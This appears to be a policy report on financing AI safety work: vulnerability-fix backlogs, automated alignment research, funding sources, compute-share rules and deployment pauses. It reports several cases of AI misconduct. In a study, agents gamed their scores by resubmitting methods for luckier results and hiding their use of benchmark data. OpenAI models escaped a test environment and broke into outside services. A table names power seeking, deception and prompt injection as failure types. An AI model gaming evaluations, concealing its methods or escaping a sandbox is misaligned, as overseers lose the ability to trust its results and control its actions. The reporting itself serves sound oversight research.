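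Money for 100 such tasks would be easy to find. If three people attempted each 16-hour task at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, the human trials would cost $720,000. But before anyone can attempt a task, somebody has to invent it, build its software environment, and write a scoring rule that a model can't satisfy by cheating. People's attempts then often expose faults in the task that have to be fixed.

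More staff can prepare many tasks at once, but each task must be designed before people can try it out. If, for example, design takes two months, human trials two and corrections two, even an unlimited budget produces no usable tasks for six months. If models' abilities double in that time, some of the new tasks will be too short by the time they are ready.

In its discussion of the study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them. A funder can pay people to look for such failures but can't commission a test for one until someone has described it.

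Evaluators no longer have enough hard tests when scores cluster near the maximum or when they can report a result only as "at least" some value. A developer that then spends more on running the old tests only measures more precisely what it already knew.

### Repairing software flaws

Security work provides unusually good data on the gap between finding a problem and fixing it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true numbers to be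 at least five times higher because it surveyed only some of its partners.

Repairs lag far behind. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 organisations supplied the partner data and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches for flaws of all severities. Even if each patch had fixed a different serious flaw, about 23,700, or 72 percent, would still have been open. The real share is probably higher, since some patches must have fixed minor flaws.

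Anthropic (2026) also publishes a dashboard for its scans of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The dashboard counts the flaws that have reached each stage.

| Stage | Flaws, as of November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
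| Maintainers acknowledge the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a fix | 629 |

The dashboard describes human review as the "rate limiting step", and review is slow. Anthropic sent 3,225 flaws straight to maintainers without review, which leaves about 28,400 that nobody outside the company has reviewed or received. But flaws are also held up at later stages. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws have gone to maintainers, so more than 4,100 have yet to be reported. Nearly 4,500 reported flaws have no fix.

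Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Clearing the backlog would take much longer. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. By early November, they had patched 629 flaws of all severities, so they fixed at most about 550 in just over five months, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, they would need about 43 months to fix the remaining reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some of those reports will turn out to be mistaken, which would shorten the backlog.

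In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, Patrick Garrity gets a bleaker count from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. Fixes in the ledger rose by only 15 between September 8 and November 2, to 217, while the total number of findings rose by 11,813. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reports 217 fixes. It's unclear why Anthropic's dashboard shows almost three times as many, though the ledger covers only 7,349 findings and reveals their details in stages. The backlog is growing by either count. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had already objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

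Leaving flaws in a queue also wastes some of the money spent on finding them. Duplicates in the ledger jumped from 2 to more than 1,600 in the same two months. Garrity attributes the jump to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. A jump that large could also come from Anthropic tidying its records all at once.

Skipping outside review shifts that work to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

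Repair can be quick when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code and employs the engineers. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser during testing, and that users of Claude Security, a product for business customers, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An extra dollar for open-source security would therefore do more good paying for maintainers' time than for another scan. Anthropic seems to agree. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the speed of verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limits progress, and in June the company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes into use.

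The number of open flaws somewhat overstates the danger, since attackers will never use most of them. VulnCheck has traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and none of the counts in the table include installation.

### Automated safety research

If experienced people are the scarcest input, the obvious remedy is to have AI do some of their work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) began from the question of how alignment research can keep up with models that already help to build their successors. In the study, Claude looked for ways in which weak models could supervise the training of stronger ones. In August, Chen and colleagues published a broader test, in which they asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train other models to stop misbehaving in ten specific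 ways.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it has represented as false when under pressure |
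| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained a small model with it and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. They shared results and code so that each could build on the others' work. A monitoring agent read the code beforehand and rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data.

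The score for each benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would close three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 60 percent with an ordinary average but zero with the geometric mean, so a method has to work on every benchmark. The evaluators also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's performance on three tests of general ability.

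The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents didn't know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the shortage of good tests also limits automated research.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

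Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and did so after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

That result overstates the agents' advantage, because they could try something, see the score and improve it, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high by chance. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. For these reasons, the researchers don't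 treat the result as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's figures for deception show how much the choice of comparison matters. Its agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. But the agents' average covers only winning methods, while the human average includes failures. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human one, which implies that the best human proposal closed well over half of the gap.

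The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, excluding the chips and the other agents, while a single human idea cost up to $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but the agents had read the same research literature in both cases. They mostly refined methods that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used one known technique.

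A second experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The scores cover only the same ten failures, so they don't show that 60 hours of automated work could replace the company's whole alignment process.

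Anthropic lists other limits. The ten failures are narrower than those that matter in products, the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some agents also cheated, and the monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. For example, some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and some hid their use of benchmark data. The monitor also ran on Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because that model's intentions tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

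### Whether capability research speeds up first

Critics of this approach expect AI to speed up most capability research before most safety research, because capability researchers have clearer targets, more compute and investors who want a quick return. If capability research ran ten times as fast and safety research twice as fast, each step in capability would come with a fifth of the safety work it gets now. People would then be less safe than before, even with faster safety research, because the models would have improved by more.

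The August study partly answers this objection. AI agents do well at capability research where they can measure progress, and they also do well at research on alignment failures that have good public benchmarks. The study's training runs were also small and cheap, whereas a new frontier model needs a large training run however quickly agents write its code. So safety research on well-understood failures need not lag behind capability research.

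The answer doesn't extend to work that is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is hard to check, including judging whether the overall evidence shows that a system is safe. It sets aside deliberate sabotage by AI researchers and argues that even honest agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human reviewers notice. A developer would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe, whereas a failure to find a solution would be obvious. People therefore have to keep doing some of the work or find reliable ways to check it, and the more they have to do themselves, the less automation can help.

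### The 1/h limit

Suppose a share h of a project needs scarce people, and AI makes the rest s times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

As s grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the factor rises towards its limit of 1/h, which is 5 when h = 0.2. At that value of h, making the automated part 10 times faster speeds up the project 3.6 times, and making it 100 times faster speeds it up 4.8 times.

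The fivefold gain is large but happens only once. If agent activity doubles every three to five and a half months, it grows fivefold in 7 to 13 months. After that, safety work that has to grow with activity would fall behind again unless h fell or more people joined.

Automation also makes those people more valuable. Without it, doubling the number of people who can do the scarce fifth of the work speeds up the project by only 11 percent, because the other four fifths take as long as before. Once AI does the rest 100 times faster, the same doubling raises the overall speedup from 4.8 times to 9.3 times. Spending on training researchers and spending on automation therefore work best together, and the training has to start first because it takes 12 to 30 months.

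Better tools for checking results would lower the share h, while careless automation raises it, as curl's maintainers found when they had to assess 25 reports to confirm six minor flaws. Nobody has published a measured value of h for safety research, and 0.2 is only an example. A laboratory could estimate its own value by recording how many hours of each project still depend on a person's judgement, and repeating the count as its agents improve.

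## Choosing who pays and tying the money to growth

Monitoring and some other protections cost more as AI use grows, so their funding needs to grow with use too. If the budget is fixed, someone has to notice the shortfall, argue for an increase and get it approved, and agent activity may have doubled again by then. The main funding sources differ in how much they rise without a new decision.

| Source | What determines the amount | If use grows eightfold in a year |
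|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of a developer's compute or budget | The total it is a share of | Rises as fast as that total |
| Levy on chips or compute | Chips sold or compute used | Rises, but by less than eightfold if each chip serves more use |
| Audit fees | Number and depth of audits | Rises little unless developers release more models |
| Insurance premiums | The insurer's estimate of future claims | Rises when the insurer next sets its price |
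| Gifts of company shares | Share price and donors' choices | May rise before use does, or fall |
| Government budgets | A political decision, often yearly | Stays the same until politicians approve more |

### A levy on chips or compute

Gan notes that Jones ends his paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk by asking whether a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs) should pay for safety research. These chips do much of the world's AI computing. The growth in revenue would depend on what the government taxed. The table applies a hypothetical 1 percent tax to four amounts that Tom's Hardware took or estimated from Anthropic's accounts.

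| Base of the levy | Proceeds, first half of 2025 | Proceeds, first half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 million | $162.9 million | 14 times |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $12.0 million | $59.3 million | 4.9 times |
| All compute | $23.3 million | $89.5 million | 3.8 times |
| Compute for serving paying customers | $10.2 million | $23.8 million | 2.3 times |

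A levy on revenue would have kept up with sales but missed internal deployment. A levy on all compute also covers internal agents and free users, so it is the better base for the risks they pose, even though compute grows more slowly than revenue.

A government that collected the levy when a chip was sold would also receive the money before the chip served any users. That helps fund work that is slow to produce results, such as training safety researchers, since a newcomer needs 12 to 30 months to become experienced.

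A chip levy has several weaknesses. It would fall on chips used by hospitals and weather forecasters as well as those used by AI developers. Developers could build data centres in countries without the levy, and a legislature short of money could spend the proceeds on something else. A flat charge per chip would raise less money for the same computing capacity as chips became more powerful, so the rate would have to be a percentage of the price or depend on computing capacity.

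### Audit fees and insurance premiums

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers to pay for safety audits from 2028. The cost of an audit depends mostly on how long the auditors work, and a model with eight times as many users doesn't take eight times as long to examine. Audit fees therefore resemble the per-model cost of testing.

Audits will also arrive late. If agent activity keeps doubling every three to five and a half months, it will be 5 to 20 times its December 2026 level by the start of 2028. Audit fees pay people to examine protection rather than provide it, and auditors may hesitate to fail a developer that chooses and pays them. Still, audits can make other sources of funding more dependable, because a promise to spend a fixed share of compute on safety is worth little if no outsider can check it.

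Insurance premiums can follow use more closely, because insurers charge more when they expect more claims. American nuclear power offers a precedent in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor operators to carry private liability insurance and, if an accident exhausts it, to all contribute to a shared pool. A similar rule for AI could make developers pay more as they deploy more agents, and insurers could offer discounts for good monitoring.

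Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion. If its yearly chance is one in a thousand, the annual premium should be about $1 million plus the insurer's costs. If the chance is one in a hundred, it should be about $10 million plus those costs. Nobody has the data to tell which estimate is closer. Insurance also mainly pays for damage after it happens, which would be no use if people had permanently lost control of AI. It is better suited to frequent, limited harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's records.

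### Gifts of company shares

Much larger sums may come from the wealth that AI companies have created. Anthropic gave nearly 850 million shares, 5 percent of its total, to a new Public Benefit Fund. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, values the stake at about $80 billion at $95 a share. The fund may receive another 2 percent of the company once Anthropic's valuation is more than 50 percent above its level at the initial public offering (IPO), which means a share price of about $124.50. A 7 percent stake would then be worth about 2.1 times what 5 percent was worth at the IPO price (7/5 × 1.5), so the fund could grow faster than the company.

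The company's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described the pledge in March 2026, when investors had recently valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which made the same pledge worth several times more.

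TechCrunch estimates that other employees may have pledged about $23 billion. Anthropic will add three shares for every share longer-serving employees donate and match newer employees' gifts one for one, which could bring in another $53 billion.

Only part of this money will go to safety. The fund's purpose is to increase AI's benefits for humanity, and its first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees will favour AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share. But even if safety received only 1 percent of the $76 billion in staff gifts and matching, that would be $760 million, or about $690,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 people working full time at AI safety organisations in September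 2025. Those organisations could not use that much money well in a year at their present size, and Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some may then put the shares in funds that pay out only when the donor recommends a grant, which could delay the money further.

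A share price follows investors' expectations of profit, not the amount of protection that users need. It would probably fall after a serious accident, just when safety groups needed more money. A group whose income depends on Anthropic's share price may also be reluctant to argue that Anthropic should slow down. Safety groups could reduce both problems by selling shares early and holding other investments, but they would miss any later rise in the price.

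### Government budgets

Governments can pay for work that no developer would profit from, and their money doesn't depend on one company's success. Britain's Alignment Project is one such fund, but it has a set amount to award, and increasing that amount would require a new decision.

Contributions from companies don't necessarily fix this. OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million and said the grant helped make the fund one of the largest for independent alignment research. The grant equals less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue, which is now about $10 billion a quarter, and it will not grow as the company does.

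Tax revenue may rise with AI companies' profits, but that doesn't oblige a government to spend more on safety. A legislature could link safety spending to revenue by giving its safety institute a set share of a compute levy. The institute would then have to ask for money only when it needed more than its share provided.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Developers can tie safety work to their own growth by promising it a fixed share of their compute. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" into aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The company described its new Superalignment team as its main research bet on the problem.

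The words "to date" fixed the amount. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, it promised 20, however much it bought later. Even if it had supplied all 20 units continuously, their share of its total compute after *t* months would have been

20% × 2^(−t/T),

where *T* is the doubling time of the total. With compute doubling every year, the share falls to 2.5 percent after three years. If it doubles every six months, as Anthropic's compute bill recently did, the share is down to 5 percent after one year and 0.3 percent after three. Deployment could grow enormously without adding anything to the promised amount.

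The pledge also had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken the promise until the four years ended in July 2027.

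Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It competed for compute in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. Sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Its co-leader Jan Leike wrote after resigning in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, puts the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

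Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources agreed that there was a shortfall but disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI had said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could perhaps have argued that their compute counted too. But it gave outsiders no figures to test that claim.

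A commitment to use at least 10 percent of all compute for safety in every quarter would avoid most of these problems. The amount would grow with the company, and a shortfall would show within three months. The developer would still have to define safety work and let an outsider check the figures. No such rule binds the leading American companies. Gan points out that the accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no compute share for safety research.

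### How Gan's model divides compute

Safety compute has to come from somewhere, and Gan's November 2026 paper asks whether a developer should take it from customers or from capability research. Let *x*, *s* and *i* be the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers:

x + s + i = 1.

At "full speed" the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task.

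Gan took his figures for full speed (18 months and a 75 percent chance that people lose control) from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example".

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Its rate of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK).

The term φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. The square root gives compute diminishing returns, so halving the research share only cuts the pace to 71 percent of what it was. The period then ends after 22.1 months instead of 18. The slowed developer reaches the later stages with more compute than it would otherwise have had, which limits the delay.

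Safety knowledge, *S*, accumulates at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s),

where σ is 0.086 units a month. The multiplier *y* depends on the safety share:

y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (s/s₀)^(1/2), with s₀ = 5%.

The first term, 1/2, stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute. The second term grows with the square root of the safety share. *y* is 1 when the share is 5 percent and 1/2 + 1/2 × 1.414, or 1.207, when it is 10 percent, a gain of about a fifth.

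Danger at any moment, which Gan calls the hazard, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here *h* is state risk, which builds up with time in use. Step risk, *k*, comes with each gain in capability, whether the gain is fast or slow. Safety knowledge scales both down. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A 75 percent chance corresponds to *H* = ln 4, or about 1.39.

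### What more safety compute achieves

Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the period. He assumes that this value is also proportional to the square root of compute, so customers' share of compute can fall by more than a fifth, from 45 to 35.2 percent, before they reach that limit. Safety research gets the difference, which raises its share to 14.8 percent.

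At that share, *y* is about 1.36, so nearly three times the safety compute produces 36 percent more learning. By month 18, the accumulated knowledge divides the hazard by about 8.2, compared with 4.7 at full speed. The difference is much smaller in the early months, with little time to learn. Over the whole period, *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.86, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7 percent.

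Spending the same budget early works better. The table shows Gan's results for rules that take all the extra compute from customers. The months are calculated from his equation for progress.

| Rule | Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% until about month 12, then 5% | 52.1% |
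| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

Using compute for safety early protects people for longer, and customers give up less because the models are weaker and total compute is smaller. Changing the share once achieves most of the gain, so a regulator wouldn't need a complicated schedule. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to about 14 percent.

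Money from a levy or a constant share of compute grows with total compute, so most of it arrives late in the period, but Gan's best rules set the safety share highest at the start. Gifts of shares and existing charitable funds are better suited to research that needs to start early, while levies and fixed shares of compute suit monitoring, whose cost rises with use.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

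At the 14.8 percent safety share, moving compute to safety from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard per unit than moving it from customers. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, which in Gan's baseline outweighs the longer exposure at each level. But each percentage point taken from capability research postpones the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days, and customers wait longer for better models.

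How much customers lose by waiting depends on how much of the freed compute they can use when capability research stops at the end of the period. If they can use all of it, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, and they lose a great deal with each month of delay. If they can't use any of it, their share stays at 45 percent, and they lose much less. The table compares how much hazard each source removes per unit of lost customer services.

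| Customers' share after the period | Hazard removed, taking from customers | Hazard removed, taking from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Equal |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The 63.5 percent threshold is the share at which taking a little more safety compute from customers costs the same as taking it from capability research. At that share, a finished frontier gives customers 34 percent more value than they had just before, since √(0.635/0.352) is about 1.34. Taking the extra compute from customers costs less above the threshold and more below it.

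The threshold rises as customers give up more, because each further unit they lose hurts them more. Once they have lost about 30 percent of the period's services, taking any further compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use everything the research frees. So a developer planning a very large increase in safety research should expect to slow capability research as well.

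### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

The 63.5 percent is customers' future share, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's present accounts. Those accounts are relevant to a different input, the share of compute that capability research uses now, which Gan sets at 50 percent in his baseline. He finds that if this share is above 64 percent, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. One percentage point is then a smaller part of the research effort, so moving it causes less delay. Customers also have less compute, so each unit is more valuable to them.

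At most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra compute for safety by slowing capability research, not by taking it from customers, whom it already can't fully supply.

But the 73 percent also includes free users, safety research and employees' everyday use of Claude. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's estimate for free use leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that is safety research, about 62 percent remains. If free use cost nothing, the same calculation gives 69 percent. The true share could therefore be above or below 64 percent, and Gan acknowledges that he can't rule out that it's below.

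His conclusion is more robust than that suggests. At 62 percent, capability research would still be the cheaper source unless customers could use nearly all the compute it freed. The conclusion fully reverses only below 42 percent, where customers are the cheaper source even if they can use none of that compute.

Other companies and years may differ. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025. A rule requiring every developer to take safety compute from the same category of spending could therefore be wrong for some of them within a year.

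### How far to trust the model

Gan assumed the hazards instead of measuring them. He set the pace of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is another of the AI Futures Project's example figures. His answer about who should pay doesn't depend on the 75 percent, since the threshold stays at 63.5 percent when he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

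The threshold depends far more on how much customers value additional compute. If value grows with the fourth root of services instead of the square root, the threshold rises to 240 percent. No customer share can be that high, so taking compute from capability research is always cheaper. If value grows with the 0.75 power of services, the threshold drops to 43 percent, and taking compute from customers is cheaper even when they can't use any freed compute. Gan notes that short-run demand for AI services fits rapidly diminishing value, which favours taking compute from research. Customers may respond differently over several years.

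The model also includes only one developer. It represents a rival as a rule that no stage of progress may be delayed by more than 12 months, so it can't show how competitors would react if one company slowed down.

A regulator must also be able to distinguish safety research from capability research. Gan tested fixed rules chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the ten cases where safety research didn't also advance capability, the best fixed rule for the 11.5 percent budget came within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator would choose from the same options. In cases where safety research did advance capability, the gap reached 5.9 points when customers could use all the freed compute. This is a good reason to commit to a fixed share early, provided someone can check what the compute is used for.

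Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. He says he checked all the output and takes responsibility for it. Because the paper draws conclusions about Anthropic, other economists should rerun the calculations without Claude. He has published a version of the model that runs in a web browser, which makes a first check easier.

### Minimum compute shares

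The AI Futures Project proposes that US law set minimum shares for how frontier developers use their compute. In its example, each developer would use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, or give the safety share to outside nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Because the minimums are percentages, the required amounts would grow with a developer's total compute.

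For Anthropic, the safety minimum would have been about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly six times its estimated spending. Customers' share would have about doubled from at most 34 percent, including free users. Nearly all the extra compute would have come from capability research, as Gan recommends from his reading of the accounts, but the amount would have been far larger than the cuts he studies.

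His equations imply that cutting the capability share from 50 to 5 percent would stretch the 18-month period to about 33 months, a delay of about 15 months that exceeds his 12-month limit. The AI Futures Project expects safety research to advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Including that effect shortens the period to about 28 months, a delay of about ten. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, so a few percentage points of unintended capability research could determine whether the policy's delay fits within the American lead.

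The proposal addresses the labelling problem by requiring developers to publish the results and code from their safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but have to share the findings with its competitors. Outside auditors with extensive access would check the records, which is easier than deciding whether each experiment is about safety.

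Publication could also make the research less useful, because companies may keep their best models and code out of experiments they have to reveal. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5 percent, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent the whole amount on capability. Five percent of Anthropic's first-half bill is about $450 million, not much more than the estimated $356 million it already used for safety research. At first, the rule would therefore affect the company's publishing more than its spending.

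A developer could get around a minimum for customers by selling compute to a friendly company that generated training data and sold it back. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. It would rely on auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties to enforce the ban.

Constant safety shares also add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time near the end of the period, when it thinks the risk is higher and more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan's best rules move safety compute to the beginning. A regulator could accommodate both positions by requiring a high safety share early and limiting capability research more tightly later, but not by fixing a single percentage for the whole period.

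IFP, an American think tank, proposes that regulators specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed one, incentives would push compute and staff out of that research and into serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. Waiting until then would mean developers give up less while the risk is low, but safety research would get its extra compute later than Gan recommends. A small permanent minimum, such as the 5 to 20 percent that the AI Futures Project wants to pilot now, would let safety research begin before any threshold was crossed.

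## Deciding when to slow deployment

A developer whose protection is running late can hold back a release, limit use or postpone training until the safeguards are ready. The earlier formula for the share of use that late protection covers shows how much this helps. If use doubles every T months and the developer keeps it constant for d of the L months that the protection takes to arrive, the share becomes

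2^(−(L − d)/T).

In the earlier example, with a 12-month wait and a 6-month doubling time, a six-week freeze raises the share from a quarter to about 29 percent, and a six-month freeze raises it to half. Short pauses therefore add little to protections that have to grow with use. They help more when a developer has found a specific fault and needs time to repair it.

Most of the slowdowns in 2026 lasted weeks. They mainly stopped training, while existing products stayed on sale.

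### What to slow and when to resume

Limits on use can take effect within a day. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was straining its compute (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A developer could also stop accepting new subscribers when use exceeds what it can monitor.

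Delaying a release protects the public from a new model, but the developer's staff may keep using it, often with weaker safeguards. Delaying training postpones the next model's risks both inside and outside the company, but doesn't reduce the risks from models already in use. A developer can also keep a finished model out of capability research for a while. This slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones.

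A slowdown needs a trigger. An incident is hard to dispute, but by then some harm has already happened. A capability threshold can trigger a slowdown before any harm, provided someone can measure the capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on November 30, proposes basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

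perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gives every token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity can't show whether a model is able to break into a network, so OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor the model.

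Someone also has to decide when the slowdown ends. A fixed date is easy to check, but the safeguards may not be ready by then. If the slowdown ends only when there is evidence that the safeguards work, whoever judges the evidence controls how long it lasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers relying on evidence. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his idea of checkpoints, at which a model that reaches a set level of capability must be shown to have specific safety properties before its developer can deploy it or develop it further.

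### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and examined each workload before letting it resume.

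On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, as it later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

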